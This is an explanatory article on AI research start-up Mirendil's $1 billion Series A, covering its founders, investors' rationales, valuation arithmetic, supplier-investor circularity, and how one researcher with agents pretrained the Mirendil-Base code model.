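# Mirendil's $1 billion Series A and its bet that small teams can do frontier AI research with agents

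## What did Mirendil announce, and what is it betting on?

Mirendil is a San Francisco company that builds AI systems to do AI research. Its founders came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 12 November 2026 it announced a $1 billion Series A, the first large round in which a start-up sells shares to investors after its seed round. The investment firms Kleiner Perkins and Clearlake Capital led the round. Google also took part, and the *Wall Street Journal* put the company's valuation at $5 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026).

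The idea behind the funding, according to Mirendil's announcement (2026), is that once agents take over the practical labour, "the size of your team stops limiting what you can build". An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly taking an action, such as writing code or running a command, and reading the result. When a program fails, a chatbot would explain why, while an agent edits the program, runs it again, reads the new error and carries on, sometimes for days.

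Mirendil wants to use agents to build AI models at the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models. This has taken large teams. According to *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, the industry's rule of thumb is that building a model with 500 billion parameters takes at least several dozen people, and big companies often use several hundred. Mirendil had about 20 researchers and engineers in June, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026). Whether 20 people with agents can replace several hundred without them depends on what work the larger team does.

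### How a laboratory makes a frontier model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that are usually a few characters long. Its parameters are the numbers inside the function that training adjusts, a little at a time, to improve its predictions.

The first step is data preparation, in which a laboratory gathers text and code, removes duplicates and decides how often the model should train on each kind of document. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, a model-building project that publishes its code, did this for a recent large run. The team started with 152 open datasets containing 18.7 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Its software removed 2.33 billion documents as duplicates. It also removed documents that shared an exact run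 of 13 words with a benchmark (a standard test for models), since training on the answers would inflate a model's score. The team then sorted the remaining documents into 200 groups, by 40 topics and five bands of quality. It did not discard documents for low quality because, as Held points out, much of the text a model receives in use is messy too. The work therefore requires engineers who can process trillions of tokens across many machines and researchers who can judge which messy data is useful.

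The architecture comes next. It is the plan of the function, and it sets how many layers of calculation the model has and how information passes between tokens. Most language models use the transformer design. Its central part, the attention mechanism, determines how much each earlier token affects the prediction of the next one. Researchers have produced many versions of attention over the past decade. Some reduce the memory a model needs and others help it with long inputs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026). Every model's input is limited by its context window, the number of tokens it can take in at once. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a context window of one million tokens, according to EconoTimes' *NEAR AI Catalog Entry Gives Claude Fable 5.2...* (2026).

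Architects also decide whether to build a mixture-of-experts model. It has many blocks of parameters but uses only some of them, the active parameters, for each token, so it can be very large while doing only as much arithmetic as a much smaller model. Choices like these require people who know the research literature and people who know the chips, because a clever design that runs slowly on the hardware wastes money.

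Theory gives little help in choosing the best data or architecture, so laboratories run small experiments, where a mistake wastes little computing time. To set its data mixture, the Marin team trained just over 1,000 small models on different proportions of the 200 groups of data. It then fitted a regression, a statistical formula that estimates benchmark scores from the proportions, and used it to guide the final mixture. *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* (2026), from the AI company Nous Research, describes an experiment on the training method itself. During the first 20 to 40% of training, models read and predicted small bags of neighbouring tokens instead of single tokens. Nous Research compared two models of 10 billion parameters, one billion of them active, and gave both the same amount of arithmetic at each step. It stopped each run at the same prediction error, and reports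 that the new method got there two to three times faster. A laboratory that wants to use the method must then judge whether it will still work on a model 50 times the size, and making such judgements is a large part of an experienced researcher's job.

Then comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model works through the prepared data and predicts each next token, and after every batch the training program shifts the parameters so that the right tokens become a little more probable. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model. People measure it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), in chip-hours or in dollars. A common estimate for training is

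C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. The six has a simple origin. To predict a token, the model needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

*Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a model that Vergnes trained alone in the evenings. It has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 65 billion tokens, which by the formula takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The run took 43 hours on eight rented Nvidia B200 chips, or 344 chip-hours, and cost $998.

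Since the formula multiplies parameters by tokens, a model 100 times as large, trained on 100 times as much text, needs 10,000 times the compute. At Vergnes's prices that comes to roughly $10 million, or about 1,600 chips for three months. This assumes the chips work together as efficiently as eight of them did, but they usually don't, because machines break mid-run and chips sit idle while they wait for one another. Cluster engineers keep the machines going. Kernel engineers write the low-level programs, or kernels, that carry out each operation on the chip. If they cut the running time of a $10 million run by a tenth, they save $1 million.

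Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and so may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and complete tasks. Trainers show the model examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Progress in AI increasingly comes from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report. Post-training specialists include reinforcement-learning researchers, engineers who build practice tasks that a computer can grade, and experts in law, medicine or programming who write and check the examples.

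Evaluation continues throughout. The natural test for a base model is prediction, such as how much probability it assigns to code outside its training data. A post-trained model has to be tested on tasks, such as fixing a bug in a real program, because a good prediction score does not guarantee that it can do them. Evaluators write tests, look for leaked answers, and decide whether a small gap between two models is real or noise.

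This division of labour accounts for much of the headcount. 杨 (2026), in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, written for the Chinese news site DoNews, lists architecture, data cleaning, cluster operations and kernel optimisation as jobs that each need dedicated staff, and says the leading laboratories' clusters have up to several hundred thousand chips. A kernel expert is rarely much use on data. The steps also affect one another, since a change of architecture can slow down the kernels and a new data mixture can invalidate earlier experiments. Laboratories prepare the next model while the current one trains, and they try many ideas at once, each of which needs somebody to write the code, watch the run and diagnose crashes.

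Mirendil most wants to automate that last kind of work. In June it hoped to automate more than half a dozen tasks, including data preparation and debugging, according to SiliconANGLE. The Next Web's list also includes designing experiments and running the next round of training.

### The bet

Mirendil has published three results to support its idea. Mirendil-Base is a base model for code. The company says one researcher and a set of agents pretrained it in three and a half months with less than $10 million of compute. Fern is the post-trained version, which Mirendil says has a context window of up to 10 million tokens. Lor is a platform on which hundreds of agents write code and run experiments for days at a time. On 13 November, Lor was open by invitation only and Mirendil still listed Fern as "coming soon", according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research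 Tools* (2026), so nearly every figure about the three comes from the company.

Mirendil is betting on two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that agents can do the hands-on work of building models well enough for a few people to direct it. The second is that a shortage of skilled people, more than a shortage of compute or data, keeps everyone else out of frontier AI research.

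Vergnes had already shown that one person can pretrain a small model for the price of a laptop. The engineering claim would be new for a lone researcher working at a scale where runs take weeks and failures are expensive. One can test it by comparing the finished model with what specialist teams have made from similar compute, and by giving agents research tasks under outside supervision.

Mirendil says it wants to bring frontier AI research within reach of "every scientist and engineer", but the researcher directing its own agents is hardly typical. The Next Web describes a staff drawn from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Mirendil-Base therefore tests the engineering claim under close to the best possible conditions. *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide to training models from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, describes how such projects tend to go elsewhere. A team gets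 100 chips for three months, picks a model size arbitrarily and assembles whatever data it can find. Six months later it has a model that nobody uses, because nobody asked what it was for. Agents that write flawless code would have helped that team finish sooner, but the model would still have gone unused.

The staffing claim looks weaker, at least in its general form, and some of the reasons come from Mirendil's own investors. Writing for Kleiner Perkins, Hamid (2026) argues in *Mirendil* that a laboratory that wants to use AI for drug discovery or robotics must first become a frontier AI laboratory, which is "expensive, slow, and out of reach for all but a handful of teams". This is compatible with a shortage of skilled people, but "expensive" covers chips as well as salaries, and Hamid does not separate them.

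Andreessen Horowitz co-led Mirendil's seed round. In *Investing in Mirendil*, written for the firm, Bornstein and Aubakirova (2026) say that training large models takes tens of billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of chips, "so talent and resources have consolidated" in a few laboratories. In this account, talent is concentrated because compute is expensive. If that is right, a tool that replaces the talent does not remove the original barrier, which is the cost of compute.

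Bornstein and Aubakirova are content to leave general-purpose frontier models to the big laboratories, so they need only claim that people are the main obstacle to building specialised models that cost millions of dollars rather than billions. That is more plausible, and rough arithmetic supports it. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, a hundred of them cost almost $9 million for three and a half months, about as much as the upper limit that Mirendil gives for its compute. Doing without the team might therefore halve the bill, and a materials-science group would not have to recruit people whom the big laboratories already employ. In a budget of tens of billions, a saving of $9 million would be negligible.

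Mirendil seems to accept part of this. According to 杨's report, the company thinks specialist labour used to be the bottleneck and that compute, data and the researcher's judgement will become the new ones. How many newcomers get in then depends on how soon they run into those limits and on what the incumbents do, since they have agents too. Anthropic said in May that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web. A small team with agents may well build things it could never have built before and still be as far behind the frontier as it was.

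## Who founded Mirendil, and who paid how much for what?

Two of Mirendil's four founders, chief executive Behnam Neyshabur and chief technology officer Harsh Mehta, worked at Anthropic on the kind of automation that Mirendil now wants to sell. They met at Google in 2019, moved to Anthropic in late 2024 and left in December 2025, according to *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026). Six months later, investors valued Mirendil at $1 billion, and by November its reported valuation was $5 billion.

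### The founders

Neyshabur's early research was about why neural networks work on data they have never seen. He is a co-inventor of SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method. In ordinary training, each step makes the small change to the parameters that most reduces the model's error. SAM adds a detour. It first shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the error worse, works out the best correction from there, and applies that correction to the original parameters. The aim is to find parameters w that minimise

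max L(w + ε), taken over all shifts ε no larger than ρ

where L is the error and ρ is a small number that the researcher picks. A model trained like this still does well when its parameters move a little, and such models often do better on new data. The price is roughly twice the arithmetic per step. SAM takes only a few lines of code, so the hard part was guessing that this kind of stability mattered and then running enough experiments to find out. Mirendil wants agents to take over the experiments and leave the guessing to people.

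At Google, Neyshabur co-led Blueshift, the team behind the mathematics model Minerva. Google built Minerva by further training a general language model on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematics. A materials-science group using Mirendil's tools might do much the same with its own data, but Blueshift had Google's chips and engineers. Neyshabur and Mehta later worked on mathematics and code for Gemini, Google's main family of models. Hamid, the Kleiner Perkins investor, says their work included pretraining, the stage Mirendil chose for its first public result.

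At Anthropic, Neyshabur co-led the Discovery team, which aimed to build an AI scientist. Mehta started the company's effort to automate its own AI research. According to Bornstein and Aubakirova of Andreessen Horowitz, he built the first version of Anthropic's research platform "initially as a team of one", then saw what it took to spread it through the company.

Mehta's platform is the closest precedent in the founders' past work for the bet they are making now. It shows that one person can start such a system, but he started it inside a laboratory that already had frontier models, many chips, and colleagues who could tell him when the results were wrong. Neither investor says how much researcher time the platform saved, which would be the most useful figure to have.

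The other two founders are Shayan Salehian and Tara Rezaei. Salehian worked at Twitter before becoming an early engineer at xAI, where he worked on the Grok models, post-training and the infrastructure that runs agents. Rezaei is a 23-year-old graduate of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and an olympiad medallist. Hamid describes her as "an early student researcher at OpenAI", while The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* calls her a former intern. Much of the public information about the founders' achievements comes from people who own part of the company and tends to be worded favourably.

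In its November announcement, Mirendil called itself "still a small team" but did not update the June headcount of about 20. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026), published ten days later, gives only the June figure.

### From $175 million in talks to $1 billion in the bank

News of the company got out in March 2026. The Information's *Ex-Anthropic Researchers Are Raising Capital For New Startup at $1 Billion Valuation* said the founders were in talks to raise $175 million, with Andreessen Horowitz and Kleiner Perkins jointly leading the round. It said the company would use AI for research in fields such as biology and materials science.

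Mirendil was describing its plan differently by the time the money arrived. Dina reports that Neyshabur told people in June that the company was doing "AI for AI for science". A university biology laboratory, for example, could pay to use Mirendil's system to build a model of drug targets without hiring a machine-learning team.

On 24 June, Mirendil announced a $200 million seed round at a $1 billion valuation. Reports differ on who led it. SiliconANGLE names Andreessen Horowitz as the sole leader and lists Kleiner Perkins as a contributor. Bornstein and Aubakirova write "we're leading the seed round", which would be true of a sole or joint leader. Dina, Rojas and MoveTheNeedle.news name both firms as leaders, which matches the arrangement The Information described in March. The two firms almost certainly led the round together, which would mean Kleiner Perkins has helped set Mirendil's price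 twice.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train on, also invested. Dina and SiliconANGLE count its investment as part of the seed round. MoveTheNeedle.news describes a later investment, which Mirendil disclosed in June without giving the amount, and Rojas also says Nvidia joined after the seed round. It is therefore unclear whether the $200 million includes Nvidia's money.

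Rojas mentions reports from September that Mirendil was negotiating a round of as much as $1 billion, which Kleiner Perkins would lead and which would value the company at $5 billion. On 21 October the company published its account of Mirendil-Base, the model that one researcher pretrained with agents. The Series A followed on 12 November, led by Kleiner Perkins and Clearlake Capital. Mirendil also named Google, Pear VC, Battery Ventures, S32, M13, Doerr Capital and Gil & Co. as investors. Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia are not on the list, but they may be among the "other new and existing investors" that Mirendil mentioned without naming.

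Mirendil has never confirmed the $5 billion figure that the *Wall Street Journal* reported. The newspaper cited people familiar with the deal, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. The figure matches the September one, but that makes it only somewhat more believable, because the same people may have been the sources both times.

Nor is it clear whether the $5 billion includes the new money. A valuation is the price per share multiplied by the number of shares. A pre-money valuation counts the shares that exist before the round, and a post-money valuation adds the new ones. New investors' share of the company is

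new money ÷ post-money valuation

If the $5 billion valuation is post-money, the new shares are 20% of the company (1 ÷ 5). If it is pre-money, the post-money valuation is $6 billion and the new shares are 16.7% (1 ÷ 6). The same two percentages apply to the seed round, which raised a fifth as much at a fifth of the valuation.

The ambiguity also makes it unclear how fast the share price rose. Mirendil was worth either $1 billion or $1.2 billion just after the seed round, and either $4 billion or $5 billion just before the Series A money came in, so a share bought in June was worth between 3.3 and 5 times as much in November. If Mirendil sold no other shares, the founders, staff and any earlier backers still hold between 64% and 69% of the company.

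Even an exact valuation would need careful interpretation. Investors in start-ups usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before the founders and staff receive anything if the company is sold cheaply. The headline valuation prices every share as if it had this protection, although shares without it are worth less. Mirendil has not published the terms of its shares.

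Mirendil has disclosed no revenue, according to Rojas, and has not said how much each investor put in, according to EconoTimes. In its announcement, the company gave no spending plan beyond saying that the round "lets us go further".

### What did the investors think they were buying?

In June, on the day the seed round was announced, Kleiner Perkins and Andreessen Horowitz both published their reasons for investing in Mirendil. The two explanations give rather different impressions of the company.

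Hamid's essay is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. He thinks that models have started to do meaningful AI research on their own, and that the lab that automates the whole cycle will have something that can keep improving towards any goal. "The loop is the product", he writes. Mirendil would train models that are good at AI research, use them to train better ones, and repeat the process.

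Bornstein and Aubakirova are more interested in customers. They want engineers outside the big laboratories to be able to adapt models to their own fields. They argue that this requires open models that anyone can build on and a research platform as good as the ones inside the laboratories. Mirendil would supply the platform, while most of the open models currently come from Chinese companies.

To explain why Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't sell such a platform, Bornstein and Aubakirova say that most big laboratories have built one for their own staff but have little reason to hand it to competitors. They point out that Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 blocked advanced AI research alongside bioweapons and cyberattacks. They also suspect that research teams are reluctant to automate their own jobs. An independent company can sell the platform without facing either problem.

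This is a good reason to think there is a gap in the market, but a weaker reason to think the gap will last. A laboratory that sees customers paying Mirendil for automated research can change its mind about selling its own tools, and it would start with better models and more chips. Rojas reports that Mirendil's platform also runs models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it relies in part on companies that might become its rivals.

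The essay's main example is Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor began by relying on other companies' models, then trained its own on top of open ones, and is now pretraining frontier models at SpaceX. Bornstein and Aubakirova take this to show that companies outside the big laboratories can do real model work, and the first two steps do show that. But Cursor took the last step, which is closest to what Mirendil promises, with the backing of a much larger company. That looks more like evidence that pretraining at the frontier still requires a rich partner.

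The two accounts also imply different funding needs. If Mirendil is a software company that sells to scientists, $1.2 billion is an enormous sum. But it is rather little for a laboratory trying to set off a cycle of self-improvement before anyone else, because the competitors spend tens of billions of dollars on training, by Andreessen Horowitz's own estimate. Mirendil mostly describes itself as the software company in its announcement, while Andreessen Horowitz, which described it as the laboratory, went on to lead the Series A.

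### Does the evidence support the price?

In June, investors were paying for four people and a plan, with very little other evidence to go on. Dina calls the seed round striking for a company with no product, and SiliconANGLE found nothing about the technology on Mirendil's website. Scarcity may have pushed up the price, since investors had few chances to back someone who had built Anthropic's internal research platform. Many researchers have left OpenAI, Google and Meta to start companies, but The Information noted that Anthropic had lost relatively few.

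By November Mirendil had more to show, though less than a $5 billion price might suggest. Rojas writes that much of the public case for the new money rests on a single pretraining result, with no commercial record to support it. Lor, the agent platform, is free during its invitation-only test, so even enthusiastic users would not show that anyone will pay for it.

Investors were reportedly discussing $5 billion in September, weeks before Mirendil published anything about Mirendil-Base, so the published result can't have been the original basis for the figure. Investors may well have seen the work in private, since the project took three and a half months and appeared in October, and must have been well under way by September. If so, they had better information than the public does, and outsiders can't check how good it was. They may also have been afraid of missing out.

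The obvious defence is that venture investors don't need proof, because they buy many small chances of a very large success and expect most to fail. If Mirendil either succeeds or becomes worthless, and we ignore dilution from later share sales, an investor who buys in at $5 billion and gives it a one-in-ten chance breaks even on average if success makes the company worth $50 billion. At a one-in-twenty chance, that figure rises to $100 billion. An investor who wants to triple their money on average, to compensate for the wait and the risk, needs $150 billion or $300 billion respectively.

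The price is not absurd, because if agents can do most of the work of AI research, a company that sells them could be worth far more than $50 billion. The weakest assumption in the calculation is that Mirendil itself would capture that value. Even if agents transform AI research, the profits might go to the laboratories that make the best models or to the companies that rent out the chips. Mirendil-Base provides some evidence about whether the automation works, but almost none about who would profit from it.

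### Other new laboratories

Investors have paid such prices before. Rojas groups Mirendil with Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Recursive Superintelligence, all young, well-funded research companies outside the established giants. Thinking Machines, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, is the most useful comparison on price. It closed a $2 billion seed round in July 2025 at a $12 billion valuation, according to Gülen (2025) in *Mira Murati’s AI startup lands massive $2B seed*. By September 2026 it was in talks to raise another $5 billion to $6 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports*.

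| Round | New money | Valuation | Share of company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirendil, seed, June 2026 | $200 million | $1 billion | 16.7% or 20% |
| Mirendil, Series A, November 2026 | $1 billion | $5 billion (reported) | 16.7% or 20% |
| Thinking Machines, seed, July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 14.3% or 16.7% |
| Thinking Machines, talks, September 2026 | $5–6 billion | at least $40 billion, pre-money | at most 11–13% |

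Where the table gives two percentages, the lower one assumes a pre-money valuation and the higher one a post-money valuation.

Mirendil's Series A raised half as much as Thinking Machines' seed round, at less than half the valuation. Mirendil looks cheap by comparison, but it could still be overpriced if investors have overpaid for this whole group of companies.

Recursive is closer to Mirendil in its aims. It too is building a system to automate AI research, and its chief executive, Richard Socher, says the system can already "outperform years of human optimization". In July it signed a multi-year contract to run that system on Amazon's cloud, according to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026). The contract is worth $410 million, equal to 41% of Mirendil's Series A. Mirendil therefore has at least one well-supplied competitor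 making nearly the same bet.

### When the suppliers are also shareholders

Mirendil will probably spend most of the $1 billion on compute, even though it can pretrain a model for less than $10 million. The round would pay for the compute of a hundred projects like Mirendil-Base. A small team's salaries can't account for much of the money. Twenty specialists at $300,000 a year cost $6 million, and even at ten times that salary they would cost $60 million a year. Mirendil could hire several hundred people, but that would fit poorly with its argument that it doesn't need them.

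Some of it will then go to companies that own part of Mirendil. Google announced in August that it would supply Mirendil with computing on its own AI chips, called TPUs, and on Nvidia systems in its cloud. Three months later, Mirendil named Google as an investor. Nvidia, a shareholder since June, also earns money from the arrangement because Google has to buy the Nvidia systems that it rents out.

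An invented example shows why people worry about this. Suppose Google buys $100 million of Mirendil's shares, and Mirendil spends the same amount renting Google's chips, which cost Google $60 million to run. Google has paid out $160 million and received $100 million, so it has spent a net $60 million on shares priced at $100 million. It can also report $100 million in sales.

This makes the sales figure a poor guide to demand. Google supplied the $100 million that the start-up spent on computing, so the sale doesn't show that a customer wanted that much computing and had its own money to pay for it. If many suppliers do this with many start-ups, the industry's revenue will partly reflect its own investments. The price of the start-up also becomes harder to interpret, because a supplier can afford to pay more for the shares than they are worth to anybody else. If the shares turn out to be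 worth $80 million, an ordinary investor who paid $100 million loses money, while Google in the example is still $20 million ahead.

A supplier that had invested in Mirendil would also lose more if it collapsed, because the supplier would lose its investment as well as a customer. This happened to telecoms equipment makers around 2000. They had lent young network companies money to buy equipment, and when those companies failed, the equipment makers lost both the loans and the orders.

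The example leaves out what Mirendil would have done without Google's investment, and much of the defence of these deals depends on that. Mirendil has to rent chips from someone. If it would have chosen Google anyway, Google would have made its $40 million profit without buying any shares, and the investment has to be judged without counting that profit. The supply contract was announced first, which is consistent with this reading, but the two companies may have been discussing an investment all along.

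The arrangement also benefits the start-up. Google says in *Mirendil taps AI Hypercomputer TPUs and GPUs for pre- and post-training applications* (Mowry, 2026) that Mirendil got access to computing "very quickly", which a small company without a long credit history may struggle to do alone. Suppliers also know the technology well, so their willingness to invest is somewhat informative. And buying shares is safer for the customer than the telecoms loans were, since Mirendil doesn't have to repay the money if things go badly.

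How much any of this distorts Mirendil's price depends mainly on who negotiated it. Lead investors normally do that, and neither of Mirendil's, Kleiner Perkins and Clearlake, sells chips. Kleiner Perkins has a different conflict of interest, because it already owned shares from the seed round and a higher price in November made them look more valuable. Accounts of the seed round don't mention Clearlake, so it probably had no earlier shares and had reason to want a low price. Mirendil also buys from companies that aren't on its published list of investors. For example, Baseten says it supports some of Mirendil's reinforcement learning, according to MoveTheNeedle.news.

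The worry applies more strongly to Thinking Machines. In September, the company was discussing a round in which Nvidia would supply about half the money, roughly $2.5 billion to $3 billion. Nvidia and its rival chipmaker AMD had both invested in the seed round. In April, Thinking Machines also expanded its contract with Google's cloud, in what eWeek's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Lands Billion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal* (2026) describes as a billion-dollar deal. When a supplier provides half of a round, its interest in future sales probably affects the price.

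The amount Google and Nvidia invested in Mirendil is unknown. If they put in $50 million between them, the circular part of the financing would matter little, but if they put in $500 million, a large part of the reported $5 billion valuation would rest on the judgement of companies that profit whenever Mirendil trains a model, whether or not the model is good.

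## How did one researcher and AI agents pretrain Mirendil-Base?

One researcher and a set of agents pretrained Mirendil-Base, a code model with between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters. Mirendil described the project in *Pretraining at scale without a pretraining team*, published on 21 October 2026. The company says the project took three and a half months, so it must have started by early July, within about two weeks of the seed round.

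According to 字母榜, the model is for researchers and engineers at frontier AI laboratories, people much like Mirendil's own staff. The company wanted to find out whether one person could do the whole job, and it set rules that made the job harder than necessary.

### The rules

The researcher and the agents started with an empty code repository, the folder that holds a software project's files. 杨 reports that they could use general open-source machine learning libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. A programmer writes a calculation, and the library runs it on the chips and works out how changing each parameter would change the result.

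Pretraining a large model takes a lot more code than that. The model is too big for one chip, so the code has to split it across hundreds or thousands of chips and pass results between them. It also has to keep every chip supplied with data, and save the model often enough that a broken machine wastes minutes of work instead of days. Most teams get this code from a pretraining framework. Hall, Zhou and Liang (2023) wrote in *Levanter* that the best-known open one at the time was probably Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which uses PyTorch. Their own framework, Levanter, uses JAX. It produces exactly the same model from the same settings, even if the run stops and resumes, so an engineer can reproduce a fault and look for its cause.

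According to 字母榜, Mirendil used no framework or inherited code, so the agents had to write the training infrastructure, architecture, training algorithm and data pipeline. They did look at popular open-source projects as examples. They had probably also seen such projects in training, because language models learn to program from public code, and the code of Megatron-LM and Levanter is public. An agent can reproduce a design it has learned without copying any files. The project is therefore good evidence that agents can do the difficult work of writing and debugging a large training system, but much weaker evidence that they could have invented one.

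The project was harder in one respect than the work Mirendil hopes to sell, because it started from scratch and Mirendil's customers would have no reason to. A robotics company that wanted its own model would download a framework and spend its time on the robots.

The training data came from GitHub, public web pages and public datasets. Mirendil bought none of it. It also ruled out synthetic data, which is text written by a model for training, and distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger model's outputs. If Mirendil-Base had learned from a frontier model's outputs, its scores might reflect that model's quality more than the work of the researcher and the agents.

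The rules can't exclude all such help. AI models wrote a fair amount of the code on GitHub, so anyone who collects it picks up some synthetic data by accident. Public datasets also contain years of other people's work. According to Held, most of the text in the 152 open datasets the Marin project gathered came from a handful of open-source laboratories.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate how much that work helps. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a published model recipe (the architecture and training settings commonly known at the time). They trained small models on different combinations of these datasets and recipes and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the oldest data to the newest improved compute efficiency 12-fold, so a model could reach the same score with a twelfth of the compute.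 Newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The largest of these models used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions, so the numbers may be quite different for a big code model. Still, anyone who started a pretraining project in 2026 could build on most of this progress, whether or not they used agents.

### Who did what?

According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the researcher chose which ideas to try and judged whether the results were sound, while the agents ran the experiments and diagnosed the ones that failed. Mirendil attributes the model's efficiency to a better architecture, careful tuning of the data mixture, other data improvements, and faster kernels, each of which takes many experiments.

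Here is an invented example of how the researcher and agents might divide the work. Suppose the researcher suspects the model would learn faster from code that comes with its own tests. An agent writes a program to find such code, makes six data mixtures with different amounts of it, and trains a small model on each. When one run crashes, the agent reads the log, finds that a corrupted file stopped the data loader, fixes the loader and restarts the run. By morning, it reports that the fourth mixture lowers the prediction error by 1%.

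The researcher then spends perhaps ten minutes deciding whether to believe the result, which took the agent hours to produce. The 1% gain might be noise, the new training files might happen to resemble the test files, or the gain might disappear in a model 50 times the size. If the researcher wrongly accepts the result, the mistake goes into the final run and could waste millions of dollars.

This is why 字母榜 doubts the project has lowered the barrier to entry much. Someone still has to make those decisions, and people who can do so for a model of this size have usually learned how at a large lab.

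The researcher also stepped in at key moments, but accounts of the project don't describe those moments or give their number. There is a count for another agent project, in which Resolution, an alignment research organisation, used agents to turn a famous 1964 result in geometry into code that a computer can check. A researcher intervened at about 30 points in the week-long main stage, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026). At that rate, there would be about 450 interventions in three and a half months. Mirendil's number could be far higher or lower, and it would be more informative than the company's emphasised figure, that agents wrote more than 99% of the code.

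杨 applies the 99% figure to experiments and troubleshooting as well as code. EconoTimes, MoveTheNeedle.news and 字母榜 apply it only to code, which makes more sense because a percentage of troubleshooting seems hard to measure.

Even for code, the number is less impressive than it looks. In a project of 200,000 lines, 1% is 2,000 lines, and important ideas can take far fewer. SAM, the training method that Neyshabur helped invent, takes only a few lines. The researcher's instructions to the agents don't count as code, and neither does the decision to throw away a week of their work. The number presumably also excludes PyTorch and JAX, which people spent years writing. Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code in May, and Anthropic still employs many researchers. A laboratory can hand over nearly all of its programming and still need most of its people if they mainly decide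 what to build and check whether it works.

None of the accounts names the models that ran the agents. Mirendil-Base didn't exist yet, so the agents must have started on other models. Mirendil's agent platform, Lor, supports other developers' models, so the agents probably ran on models from a bigger laboratory. In that case, some of the skill in the project came from that laboratory. Mirendil kept other models' outputs out of the training data, but another company's model may well have written the program that processed the data and suggested the settings for the final run.

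It is also unclear what the rest of Mirendil's small staff contributed. SiliconANGLE reported in June that a Mirendil job posting mentioned plans to develop new variants of existing architectures, but nothing shows that this work went into Mirendil-Base. The company says it "runs on Lor every day". If the researcher used Lor, or an early version of it, then the engineers who built it contributed a lot that the phrase "one researcher" leaves out. Colleagues may also have suggested ideas or spotted mistakes. It's safest to assume that Mirendil assigned one person to the project, who had some help.

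### How much training does $10 million buy?

According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the $10 million limit covers the final run, the smaller experiments before it, data processing and the agents' use of language models, but not salaries. Accounts of the project don't break down the total or give the number of training tokens, but rough arithmetic can narrow the possibilities.

For illustration, suppose Mirendil spent the full $10 million on chips at $2.50 an hour each, and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

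$10 million ÷ $2.50 = 4 million chip-hours

4 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 1,600 chips running day and night for three and a half months. Training compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens, so if the model has 20 billion active parameters, the number of tokens is

5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 20 billion) ≈ 48 trillion

This is probably too many tokens. Marin's 152 datasets held 25.25 trillion tokens, and about 23 trillion remained after Held and his colleagues removed duplicates and benchmark answers. To reach that number, Mirendil would have had to train twice on a collection of that size, and Marin's collection covers every subject, while Mirendil wanted a model for code. It seems more likely that a good part of the money was spent on things other than the final run, although repeating good documents is normal and Mirendil may have found a lot more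 code on GitHub.

The table shows how many tokens the final run could have used, in trillions, under different assumptions.

| Share of the $10 million spent on the final run | 10 billion active parameters | 20 billion | 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96 | 48 | 24 |
| 50% | 48 | 24 | 12 |
| 25% | 24 | 12 | 6 |

The assumption of 20 billion active parameters suits a model at the top of the size range Mirendil gives. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Mirendil used for comparison, has 2.78 trillion parameters, just under 4% of which (104.2 billion) are active, according to its technical paper, *Kimi K3*. If Mirendil-Base is a mixture-of-experts model with a similar proportion, it has about 20 billion active parameters if its total size is 500 billion, but only about 4 billion if its total is 100 billion. Training the smaller version on 24 trillion tokens would cost $1 million at the assumed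 prices. Because the size range is so wide, outsiders can't tell whether the final run took most of the budget or a small part of it.

The agents' tokens may have been a large expense. Resolution estimates that its week of work cost $135,000 in tokens, nearly all of which the agents read rather than wrote. Fifteen weeks at that rate would cost about $2 million, a fifth of Mirendil's limit.

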